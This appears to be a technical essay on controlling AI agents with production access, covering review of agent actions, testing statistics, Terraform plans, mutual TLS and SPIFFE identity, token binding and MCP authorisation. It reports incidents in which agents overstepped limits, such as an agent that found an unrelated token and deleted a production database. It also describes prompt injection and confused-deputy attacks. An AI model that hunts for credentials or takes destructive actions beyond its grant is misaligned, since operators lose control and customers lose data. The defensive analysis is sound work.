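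| Does it stay fixed? | Yes, once approved | Until the model, tools or stored notes change | There is nothing to fix in advance |
| Can a reader infer the effects? | About as well as with a person's code | Barely | Often, for a single call with a known target |

An agent's finished code is ordinary text that a reviewer can treat like anyone else's, but the volume is an obstacle. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) says that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a new Amazon product that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. A person could read all of that code given enough time.

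The agent's program is harder to review, even for a careful team. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on the servers behind Kiro. Its configuration, operating rules and 107 playbooks for particular kinds of alarm are plain files, which the team's engineers review like code. But the system also stores engineers' corrections and adds them to every later session, and the agent searches an archive of its past investigations. An engineer who has approved every file has therefore not seen everything the agent will read later. The team can also switch to a different model without changing the design. Somarouthu admits that the pipeline for storing lessons once accepted "whatever text was pending". The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, so a bad lesson might lead it to a wrong diagnosis but could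 not make it delete anything in those accounts.

A live API call to delete snapshot 17 is short and clear, and an engineer who knows what the snapshot contains can judge it in seconds. But nobody can review it before the agent sends it unless another program holds it for a person's approval.

### Why the same instruction can lead to different actions

Reviewers can solve this problem for a fixed script by watching what it does in trials and approving that behaviour, but an agent's calls can change between the trial and the live run.

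One is deliberate randomness. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose the model is about to name an operation and gives "delete" a probability of 0.6 and "resize" 0.4. If that step were run many times, about six runs in ten would delete the resource and the rest would resize it.

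A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, or 69% and 31% after rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the more likely token's share approaches 100%, so software set to zero picks the most likely token every time.

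Even at temperature zero, a model's output can vary because of rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so an agent that writes "delete" instead of "resize" may go on to carry out a different task. Engineers can build servers that avoid this, though it usually makes them slower, and a customer renting a model may not be able to require it.

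The model itself may also change. A provider can replace the model version without changing the name the customer's software uses, and can alter the instructions or filters around the model. Requesting a specific dated version helps until the provider retires it.

In production, changes in context probably matter most. The model's input changes when the snapshots in the order database differ from yesterday's, someone edits the documentation, or a customer opens a support ticket. If an agent read the outdated page in Amazon's wiki at temperature zero, it might draw the same wrong conclusion every time. After someone corrected the page, the agent might give different advice even though its own program hadn't changed.

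Setting the temperature to zero therefore makes an agent more repeatable, but a reviewer still cannot check in advance what it will do. A perfectly repeatable agent would always make the same call when given exactly the same context, but the reviewer does not have the contexts it will receive in future and could not predict its response by reading the model's billions of parameters. Repeatability does help investigators reconstruct a failure if they have kept the full context.

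### What 300 clean test runs can show

A company can still test an agent many times and count the failures. But even if the shop runs its storage agent 300 times on realistic tasks and the agent never deletes anything it should have kept, the true failure rate could be too high for production.

If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians commonly set the upper bound on p at the value where this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1% per run. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation.

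Suppose the company uses the agent 200 times a day, with a failure rate of 1%. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is then 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and the average is two failures a day.

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the company cannot tell from 300 clean runs whether its agent never fails or fails most days. It would need about 60,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound on the daily risk down to 1%.

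The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative of real use. Running the same prompt 300 times at temperature zero satisfies neither condition, because it amounts to little more than one test. Trials in staging miss conditions found only in production, such as a forgotten credential in a file. An attacker who writes a malicious support ticket is looking for the rare input on which the agent fails, so the failure rate on ordinary tickets is a poor measure of the danger. If the provider changes the model, the old runs come from a system the company no longer uses.

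Testing is still useful, since 300 runs would very probably expose an agent that fails one time in twenty. But test results are a poor basis for letting an agent delete a database, because even a single failure may be unacceptable.

### Turning an action back into a file

A company can address these problems by letting the agent decide what to do but making it write the decision down, so that a reviewer has something fixed to read. Engineers managed infrastructure this way long before they had agents.

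Terraform, for example, is a widely used program for managing cloud resources. Engineers write text files describing the servers and databases they want. Terraform compares the files with what exists and prints a plan, a list of the resources it would create, change, replace or destroy. It can save that plan as a file, and when someone later applies the saved plan, Terraform carries out those operations without working out new ones. CloudFormation has a similar feature called a change set, which shows whether an update would replace a resource before the update runs. If Quinn is right about how the Cost Explorer environment came down, a change set could have shown a reviewer the replacement in advance.

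Other services let users stage changes, which means collecting edits and displaying them together before any take effect. An agent can also propose a change in a pull request, such as a script that alters a database table. A release system runs the script after a colleague approves it.

In each case the model's unpredictability affects only what the agent proposes before the review. The agent might propose something different if someone ran it again, but the company will run the exact file that the reviewer sees. An entry in that file reading "destroy: order database" is easy to understand.

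This protects production only if the agent cannot act without the plan. The agent needs permission to read the live system and write a proposal, while a separate release system holds the credential needed to make changes. An agent can skip the plan if it works under an engineer's full permissions, as the Financial Times says Kiro did, or if it finds an administrator's token in a file, as PocketOS's agent did.

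A plan also omits a lot. It might show that an environment will be replaced but not that the service will be down for 13 hours. Some values, such as the address of a server that does not exist yet, appear only when someone applies the plan. If the plan starts a script on the new server, the reviewer has to read that script too.

### Delay and drift

Code review takes time, which is scarcest when a live system is failing. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. The agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call only had to read it and choose what to do. If the repair needs a pull request and two reviewers, someone has to wake a second colleague while customers wait.

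Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. The remaining 3.1% may carry nearly all the risk of damage. A company can allow the read-only calls without a plan, as long as the data is not too sensitive to show to the agent. Requiring a plan would also do the most harm to these calls, because each query depends on the previous result.

A company can review repairs for common emergencies in advance. Engineers might approve a script that returns the shop's website to its previous release and another that restarts a server, and let the agent run either one at night. The agent still decides when to run them, so it could restart the wrong server, but it cannot invent a new operation. An unfamiliar failure will still need a new plan or a person acting directly. Skipping review to save ten minutes is not worthwhile if the quick repair causes a 13-hour outage.

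Waiting creates another problem, because the live system keeps changing after the reviewer approves the file. Suppose the shop's agent proposes on Monday to delete server 12, which has been idle for a month, and a reviewer rightly approves. On Tuesday an engineer moves the invoicing program to server 12. On Wednesday the release system applies the unchanged plan and deletes the server, even though it is now in use.

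Terraform catches some of this drift. It keeps a record of the resources it manages and rejects a saved plan if that record has changed since it made the plan. But changing a server by hand does not update the record, and Terraform does not recheck all the live resources before applying a saved plan. Companies can reduce the risk by having plans expire after an hour or so, or by generating a fresh plan just before the change and stopping if it differs from the approved one.

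Commands that select their targets by description are especially exposed to changes made after review. "Delete snapshot 17" names its target, whereas "Delete every order marked as a test" can keep the same wording and delete different orders, depending on what the database contains when it runs. If a colleague has marked 500 real orders as tests since the review, the command deletes them too. A list of specific identifiers is longer and duller to read, but it ties the approval to items the reviewer could have looked up. A policy check when the command runs can then block a deletion that no longer matches the approved list.

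### Whether anyone reads the changes

All of this relies on reviewers having time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that. It studies a business-software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

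The company achieved its doubling in pull requests per active developer after ten months. The monthly figure rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Measure of review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | Baseline | About double |
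| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew roughly ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which.

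This did not obviously damage the software. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change than to open a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught the important mistakes, or much of the earlier human review may have added little. He et al. claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss outages, undetected defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and they did not look at agents with production access. Such agents could mistakenly delete something, which may not be reversible in the way that mistakes in ordinary code often are.

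Other evidence supports this but is weaker. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a code-scanning tool. Amazon's developers were also under pressure to use AI. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, mentions a goal of having 80% of them use AI coding tools every week. Quinn objects that Amazon's new peer reviews need the kind of people it had been laying off. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

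If a company sends its agents' production changes through pull requests, those changes join the same queue. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review. Infrastructure plans are an obvious place to start, because software can send only the plans that delete or replace something to a person. But that filter would let through a change like the LiteLLM job on Railway.

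## How mutual TLS gives an agent a verifiable identity

When PocketOS's agent deleted the production database, Railway's API could check only the token sent with the request. The token was valid, and the API could not distinguish an AI agent from the command-line tool Crane had made the token for. A workload identity lets an API check which program is calling.

The check relies on a pair of keys. A program keeps its private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the public key can verify those signatures but cannot use it to produce new ones. A certificate is a short file in which a certificate authority, an issuer that both sides trust, states that a public key belongs to a particular name. To connect to the cloud provider's gateway over mutual TLS, the shop's storage agent must prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate.

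### Why the IETF draft treats an agent as a workload

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on guidance for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies could combine existing standards instead of inventing new ones. It had four authors in March and six by July, from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Most of these companies sell identity or security products, so they have an interest in what the guidance recommends, but they also know the existing standards well.

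The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By 9 September 2026 it had replaced the July text with a working-group document called draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, but it is still a work in progress and nobody has to follow it.

The July text defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it reaches a stopping condition. "Workload" is the industry's word for a running program, such as the shop's billing service. The definition is useful because companies already know how to identify workloads, and a program is no harder to identify when a language model makes its next call less predictable.

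Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, for much the same reasons as NIST, and add that such keys are hard to replace regularly. Railway's token was such a key. The draft allows some bearer credentials if they are short-lived.

Some members of the group objected to the definition. According to the notes of the July IETF meeting, one participant opposed adoption for the time being because he thought the draft conflated different things, and another said that not every agent is a workload. Yaron Sheffer, who supports the draft, had been more specific in a June review, quoted by Bu (2026) in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. Sheffer thinks the model suits programs that a company builds and runs itself, but suits agents from outside vendors much less well, because the company may be unable to verify what is running or control when an agent's identity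 begins and ends.

PocketOS is close to Sheffer's difficult case because its agent ran in another company's code editor and found the token on the user's machine. According to the IETF notes from the group's June meeting, the device-management software that companies install on employees' computers could supply evidence about programs on those computers. This use of the software is less developed than the equivalent for servers, where the method works best.

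### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue a certificate

The draft's identity layers build on one another, starting with the identifier. Every agent must have exactly one, and it must stay the same for as long as the identity exists. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for such identifiers. The storage agent's might be:

`spiffe://shop.example/agents/storage-cleanup`

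The first part, `shop.example`, is the trust domain, the set of programs whose identities the shop issues. The rest names the agent. The identifier is not secret, so knowing it does not prove that a program is the agent.

Before issuing a credential, the shop has to confirm that the program asking for it is the storage agent. Engineers call this attestation. Kasselman and colleagues use the broader term "posture assessment", which can include evidence from security hardware, software integrity checks, and information about where a program is running.

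SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, does this with a central server and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it contains no language model.) The process works like this:

1. An administrator registers the identifier and lists what a program must look like to receive it. The storage agent might have to run under a particular user account, from a program file with a particular hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
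2. The helper proves to the server which machine it is running on. On a rented machine, it can send a statement of the machine's identity that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The storage agent starts up and asks the helper for its identity over a channel that only programs on the same machine can use. It does not give a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the channel, then looks up that process's account and program file.
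5. If the details match the registration, the helper gives the process a private key and a certificate that contains the identifier. The server has signed the certificate, but it never sees the private key.

The storage agent therefore needs no starting secret. Nobody has to get it running by pasting a permanent key into a configuration file, one of the habits that NIST warns about.

Attestation verifies which program is running but not what it is about to do. If the storage agent reads a malicious support ticket, the text in its context changes, but its account, program file and machine stay the same, so SPIRE would still correctly issue the certificate.

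The certificate expires quickly. SPIRE's default lifetime is one hour, and the helper normally obtains a replacement about halfway through. Kasselman and colleagues want an expiry time on every agent credential and recommend short lifetimes, so that a stolen credential soon becomes useless. They also tie posture assessment to each renewal, which gives the company a regular opportunity to stop vouching for a program.

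### The handshake, message by message

Once it has a certificate, the storage agent can connect to the gateway. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, the two sides exchange these messages before the agent sends its request:

| Sender | Message | Content | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | ClientHello | A random number, a temporary public key and the encryption methods it supports | Nothing yet about identity |
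| Gateway | ServerHello | Its own random number, temporary public key and choice of method | Both sides can compute a shared secret and encrypt what follows |
| Gateway | EncryptedExtensions | Remaining settings | Nothing about identity |
| Gateway | CertificateRequest | A request for the client's certificate | The gateway wants the agent to identify itself |
| Gateway | Certificate | The gateway's certificate | An authority has linked the gateway's name to a public key |
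| Gateway | CertificateVerify | A signature over the exchange so far | The sender holds the gateway's private key |
| Gateway | Finished | A check value computed with the shared secret | Nobody has altered the earlier messages |
| Agent | Certificate | The agent's certificate | An authority has linked the agent's identifier to a public key |
| Agent | CertificateVerify | A signature over the exchange so far | The sender holds the agent's private key |
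| Agent | Finished | A check value computed with the shared secret | The agent saw the same exchange as the gateway |

The temporary keys let the two sides agree on a secret even if someone is listening. In a simplified version, both sides start with the public numbers 5 and 23. The agent secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The gateway secretly picks 15 and does the same with 5¹⁵, which gives 19. The agent then raises 19 to the power of 6, the gateway raises 8 to the power of 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is the shared secret. The listener has seen only 5, 23, 8 and 19. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trial and error, but with the far larger numbers in real systems, no known method is fast enough to find it on an ordinary computer.

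The handshake needs certificates and signatures as well as a shared secret, because the agent could agree on a secret with an impostor without knowing it.

The certificate authority's signature proves that the authority linked an identifier to a public key, but not that the sender is the program in question, because anyone can send a copy of a certificate. The sender proves its identity with the signature in CertificateVerify, which only the holder of the private key can produce. This signature covers a hash of all the earlier messages, including both sides' random numbers, so a signature recorded from one connection would not be valid in a later one. Each side also signs a label for its role, which prevents anyone from passing off the gateway's signature as the agent's.

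The gateway then reads the SPIFFE identifier from the agent's certificate and checks that the right authority issued it. According to notes from an earlier IETF meeting, this check is the main thing the group's mutual TLS draft adds to ordinary mutual TLS. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed the draft at eight pages in June 2026.

The gateway has now identified the caller as `storage-cleanup`, but it still has to decide whether the agent may delete snapshot 17. Sheffer points out that, for a simple call inside one company, the gateway can look up the identifier in its own rules without any further infrastructure. When an agent acts for a user, the gateway also needs information about the user. Kasselman and colleagues rely on OAuth, a standard for delegating access, to provide it.

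The handshake happens only at the start of a connection. TLS does not automatically close the connection when a certificate expires, so an agent that connected at noon with a one-hour certificate might still be sending requests at 3 p.m. A company that relies on short certificate lifetimes has to make its gateways close old connections.

### Tying a token to a private key

Many APIs will keep using tokens, because a token can carry a scope and the name of a user. Two standards can tie a token to a private key, so that a copied token doesn't work without the key.

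RFC 8705, an IETF standard from 2020, defines a way to tie an access token to a certificate. When the storage agent connects over mutual TLS to the service that issues tokens, the service writes a hash of the agent's certificate into the token. When the agent later calls the gateway, also over mutual TLS, the gateway hashes the certificate on that connection and refuses the request if the result doesn't match the hash in the token. A thief who stole the token and copied the certificate still could not complete the handshake without the agent's private key.

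A token bound to a certificate's hash fails as soon as the agent connects with a renewed certificate, because the new certificate has a different hash. If SPIRE replaces the certificate every half hour, the agent also needs a new token every half hour.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) does not need client certificates. The program creates a key pair, and the token contains a hash of the public key. With every request, the program sends a signed statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The gateway checks that the signature was made with the key pair whose public key hash is in the token. It can also reject a statement that is too old or that it has already received.

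A DPoP statement does not cover the request body. That would matter for an API like Railway's, because GraphQL puts the operation in the body and normally sends every operation to the same address. A statement signed for a domain change would look the same as one signed for `volumeDelete`. Encryption prevents outsiders from changing the body in transit, but a compromised proxy that handles the decrypted request could swap one operation for another. Signing a hash of the body as well would prevent this.

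### A bound token found on disk

Railway might have saved the database by binding Crane's token to a private key, depending on where the key was and what the agent could do with it.

| Who makes the call | Ordinary bearer token | Token bound to a key |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the token but not the key | Succeeds | Fails |
| An agent that finds the token, with the key out of its reach | Succeeds | Fails |
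| An agent that finds the token and the key file | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| An agent that cannot copy the key but can run a program that uses it | Succeeds | Succeeds, if the program can make that call |
| The rightful agent, making a bad decision | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Mutual TLS would have stopped PocketOS's agent only if the agent couldn't reach the key, which is far from certain on a developer's machine. Railway's command-line tool would have needed the key to manage domains, so the key would probably have been in a file that the developer's account could open, and so could an agent running under that account. The agent had already searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file, so having to find a second file might not have delayed it much.

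Kasselman and colleagues suggest protecting keys with security hardware where it is available. The hardware signs messages without releasing the key, so a thief cannot take the key to another machine. However, the hardware will usually sign for any program that has permission to use it. An agent that can run commands might run Railway's tool, which would request a signature from the hardware for the agent.

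The July text also requires that the language model have no access to an agent's credentials. Sheffer had asked for this rule in his review because the model is the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, and a malicious instruction could get it to reveal a key. Bu proposes putting the keys behind a separate component that receives a limited request from the model and can reject it. In the shop's case, the model would send a request to delete snapshot 17, and a small program would check the request, sign it and send it to the gateway.

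Keeping the key out of the text that the model reads is not enough for a coding agent, because the agent runs commands that the model writes, and those commands can open any file that the agent's account can open. The signing program therefore has to run under a different account or on a different machine. The agent could then request only the operations that the signing program accepts. If that program had handled only domains, PocketOS's agent could not have deleted a volume.

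But the list of accepted operations sets the limit in that arrangement. If the shop allows its storage agent to delete snapshots and the agent picks the wrong one, the snapshot is lost even though every signature is genuine. Amazon's Cost Explorer outage is similar. With its own certificate, Kiro would have appeared in the logs under its own name, and AWS could have given it a narrower role than the engineer's. If AWS had given it the same role, the certificate would not have prevented the outage.

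### Keeping the certificates valid

A company that uses short-lived certificates can't let the service that issues them fail for long. If 500 agents each renew a one-hour certificate every half hour, the certificate authority issues 24,000 certificates a day. If the SPIRE server fails just as an agent is about to renew, that agent has about 30 minutes before it can no longer open new connections. Agents across the company will start to fail at around the same time. Longer lifetimes would give engineers more time to repair the server, but also give a thief more time to use a stolen key.

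The certificate authority also becomes a target, because anyone who controls it can issue a valid certificate for any agent in the trust domain. A careless entry in the list of registered identifiers could also give the storage agent's identity to every program that runs under a shared user account.

Short certificate lifetimes make it easier to shut an agent out, because the company can stop renewing the agent's certificate and wait for it to expire. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an Anthropic employee that does not represent Anthropic's position, shows how to calculate the wait. A platform that hosts agents signs a short statement of an agent's identity, which the agent exchanges for an access token. After the platform stops signing, access can continue for the remaining life of the last statement plus the life of the last token. In Carleton's example,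 the statement lasts five minutes. If the token lasted an hour, a retired agent could keep working for up to 65 minutes.

That is much better than a key that works for years, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. To stop an agent in the middle of a harmful task, a company also needs a way to reject the agent's calls immediately.

Sheffer found that the draft did not cover how to retire agents. He wanted it to cover withdrawing credentials and specify how long companies should keep a retired agent's identifier so that investigators can interpret old logs. The July text still lists only two phases, first issue and renewal.

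### Several agents behind one identity

SPIRE issues identities to processes, and one process can run many AI agents. Suppose the shop runs a program that starts one agent to clean up storage, another to answer support tickets and a third to compile sales figures. If all three share a process, they share its certificate, and the gateway treats them as a single caller. That caller needs the combined permissions of all three, so the support agent, which reads text from strangers, can delete snapshots.

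The problem also arises when one agent starts others to handle parts of a task. At the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that act with the credentials of the agent in charge, so that every request appears to come from that agent. Jeff Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Inside one process this is easy, because every sub-agent can use the same key. But proof of possession only keeps out programs that don't have the key, so it can't distinguish between sub-agents that share it.

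Carleton explains why companies let agents share a connection even when they know they shouldn't. On platforms that host agents, staff may create one for each chat channel or code repository, but the person who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials for the systems it will use. The company therefore connects the platform to those systems once, and all its agents share that connection, which leaves the systems with no way to distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

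Carleton proposes that an administrator approve the platform once. The platform then gives each agent a permanent identifier, such as `wimse://acme.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e`, and signs a statement vouching for the agent whenever it needs a token. A service accepts a new agent the first time it appears, but grants it only the permissions that the service's administrator has assigned to agents with the same properties. This would restore separate names in the logs without a separate registration for each agent. However, the service has to trust the platform to keep its agents apart, and the signed statements are themselves bearer credentials, which Carleton lists as a gap still to be addressed.

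It is currently safer to run each agent with production access in its own process, under its own account, with its own identifier. This takes more computing resources and administration, but it lets the shop grant permission to delete snapshots only to the storage agent.

### Where a proxy ends the connection

A TLS handshake identifies the program at the other end of the connection, which may not be the program that made the request. Large services usually place a proxy or load balancer in front of their servers. It accepts the agent's connection, decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the server that will handle it. That server sees the proxy's certificate instead of the storage agent's. (Companies sometimes decrypt outgoing traffic on purpose in order to inspect it, with the same effect.)

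The proxy can copy the agent's identifier into a header, a labelled line at the top of the request. The server then has to trust the proxy completely, and the company has to make sure nobody can bypass the proxy and send the server a forged header.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing the request itself in such cases. The agent holds a Workload Identity Token, a signed file that links its identifier to a public key, much as a certificate does. An IETF draft on these credentials requires the agent to prove that it also holds the matching private key. It can attach a Workload Proof Token, a short-lived signed statement that names the intended recipient and contains a hash of the identity token. Or it can use HTTP Message Signatures to sign parts of the request directly, including the method, the address and a hash of the body.

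The signature travels with the request, so the server can check it no matter how many proxies are in between. The hash of the body also addresses DPoP's weakness on a GraphQL API, because a proxy that replaced a domain change with `volumeDelete` would invalidate the signature.

Someone who captures a signed request may be able to send it again, because the signature is not tied to a particular connection. Kasselman and colleagues list the usual defences, which include short lifetimes, a named recipient and unique numbers that the server accepts only once. Replaying "restore yesterday's database" could erase a day's orders, though replaying "delete snapshot 17" would do little because the snapshot would already be gone.

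Proxies also change requests for legitimate reasons, and any change to a signed part breaks the signature. According to the July IETF notes, the HTTP signature draft now includes the intended recipient in the signature, so that this information survives when a proxy rewrites the address. The draft also lets a server sign its response and link it to the original request. Without that link, an attacker could answer one request with a genuine response to another, and an agent might, for example, act on last month's list of idle servers. Signed responses are optional, however. When Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could remove the signature, Sheffer replied that this depended on how a company configured its systems.

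Companies can combine mutual TLS with signed requests. In an example from an older IETF draft, one service calls a second over mutual TLS, and the second calls a third with a signed request. The standards for signed requests are newer than mutual TLS, and in early September 2026 the IETF group was still discussing final comments on the HTTP signature draft.

### What mutual TLS costs in time

Mutual authentication adds little delay. On a new connection, the agent normally needs one round trip to establish contact and another for the TLS 1.3 handshake before it can send its request. It sends its certificate and signature in the same batch of messages as the request, so they add no round trips. If a round trip to the gateway takes 40 milliseconds, setup takes about 80 milliseconds with or without a client certificate. Creating and checking the client's signature usually adds milliseconds or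 less. If the agent makes 200 calls over one connection, the 80 milliseconds of setup average 0.4 milliseconds per call.

The software that companies use to add mutual TLS to existing programs can create larger overhead. A service mesh is a layer of proxies that encrypts and authenticates traffic between a company's programs, so developers don't have to build this into each one. In the traditional design, every program has its own proxy, called a sidecar, and each request passes through two of them.

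If the proxies lengthened a call from 3 milliseconds to 8, the agent would hardly slow down, because the model might spend several seconds choosing the next call. The delay matters more for the services behind the API, where one request from an agent can set off dozens of internal calls in sequence. Fifty such calls at 5 extra milliseconds each would add a quarter of a second.

Istio, a widely used service mesh, can also run in an "ambient" mode, in which the programs on each machine share one proxy instead of each having a sidecar. The shared proxy holds the private keys of every program on its machine that uses the mesh, so an attacker who took control of it could impersonate all of them. A company could reduce that risk by running agents with production access on dedicated machines.

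## How an agent receives limited authority from a user

A certificate can prove that an agent called `release-helper` is calling the shop's systems, but not that anybody asked it to. Suppose Maria, an administrator at the shop, asks the agent to restart the frozen checkout service in staging. Her account can restart or delete any service in staging or production, but the agent only needs to restart one. If she gives it her password or an account token, it can do everything she can. With OAuth, she instead approves a limited grant without showing the agent her password, and a separate server issues the agent a token for that grant.

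### What MCP requires of each party

The agent reaches the shop's systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Railway's tool server uses. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 version, divides authorisation between three programs. The client is the part of the agent's software that sends requests. The tool server offers the tools and checks tokens. The authorisation server signs Maria in, asks for her consent and issues the tokens.

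| Program | What it must do | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Client | State which tool server each token is for, and protect the login against interception | Whether to start afresh with fewer permissions for a new task |
| Tool server | Publish which authorisation server it uses, refuse tokens issued for anyone else, and never forward a token it received | How broad each scope is, and how it gets access to other services |
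| Authorisation server | Follow OAuth 2.1 and send users back only to addresses registered in advance | How it decides what to grant, and exactly how long tokens last |

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only connections over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A tool server that runs on the developer's own machine and communicates directly with the client should take its credentials from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. In practice, that has often meant a permanent key. The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) reproduced setup instructions for the official Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers, all of which asked for a fixed token or secret key. An agent on the same machine might find such a key, as PocketOS's agent found a token.

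The three-way division dates from 2025. That March, an example in Model Context Protocol (2025) still had the tool server issue its own tokens. The June revision of Model Context Protocol (2025) made tool servers responsible only for checking tokens. It also required clients to state where they meant to use each token, so that a malicious tool server could not collect tokens that worked elsewhere. According to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, the change meant that tool servers no longer had to sign users in. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way to request further permissions as needed.

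Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July 2026 version, lists mainly changes outside authorisation, but two smaller ones affect agents that use several authorisation servers. A client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another, and it must check which server a login reply came from if the reply names one. The same version removed sessions from the protocol. Every request must carry its token, so a tool server can refuse a call even after accepting earlier ones.

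### From consent to API call

For Maria's restart, the full sequence looks like this:

1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The tool server refuses, tells the client where to find its login details, and should also name the scope the call needs, such as `service:restart`.
2. The client looks up the authorisation server and identifies itself.
3. The client invents a random secret and opens a login page in Maria's browser. The link contains a hash of the secret, the scope it wants and the address of the tool server.
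4. Maria signs in and reads a consent page. If she approves, the authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with a short code.
5. The client checks that the reply came from the authorisation server it started with, then sends that server the code and the original secret.
6. The authorisation server hashes the secret, compares the result with the hash from step 3 and returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the client can use to obtain new access tokens without asking Maria again.
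7. The client repeats its call with the access token. The tool server checks that the token is still valid, covers restarts, and names this tool server as its audience, meaning its intended recipient.
8. The tool server calls the shop's control API, using a different token, and the control API restarts the service.

The secret in steps 3 to 6 is part of a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without the secret.

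PKCE does not help if the client sends both the authorisation code and the secret to an attacker. An attacker who controls one of the agent's authorisation servers might trick the client into doing this with a code issued by an honest server. Step 5 prevents this, but as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains, only if the honest server includes its name in its replies. The current version of the protocol recommends that servers do so, and a later version will probably require it.

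The audience check in step 7 has a similar dependency. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a token is tied to one recipient only if the authorisation server supports this. The tool server must reject any token it can't confirm was meant for it.

Maria's consent page also doesn't prove which program on her machine is waiting for the code. A client can identify itself with a web address where its maker publishes a description of it, but this shows only who controls the address. A malicious program could give the address of a well-known agent, and Maria would see that agent's name on the page.

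Step 1 affects least privilege because, if the tool server's refusal names no scope, the client requests every scope that the server advertises. The advertised list is supposed to contain only basic scopes, and Model Context Protocol describes publishing every scope as a common mistake. A shop that made this mistake would ask Maria to approve restarting, resizing and deleting when the agent needed only one restart.

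### Why a tool server must not forward a token

In step 8, forwarding the token from step 7 would be easier than getting a second one. MCP forbids it.

Suppose the shop's authorisation server also issues tokens for a meeting-notes tool. An attacker breaks into that tool and steals Maria's token, which only permits reading notes. The attacker sends it to the operations tool server with a request to delete the production checkout service. Because the tool server is badly written, it checks that the shop's authorisation server issued the token but not which service it was issued for, and forwards the token with the request. The control API relies on the tool server's checks, reads Maria's name from the token, looks up her role and deletes the service.

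The attacker could not reach the control API directly, but could reach it through the tool server, which made the tool server a confused deputy. An audience check would have stopped the attack at the tool server.

Forwarding a token causes problems even when the tool server checks the token. The control API has to accept the forwarded token, so anyone who holds it can call the API directly and bypass the tool server's limits, such as a maximum number of restarts per hour. The control API's log may also attribute the request to the wrong program.

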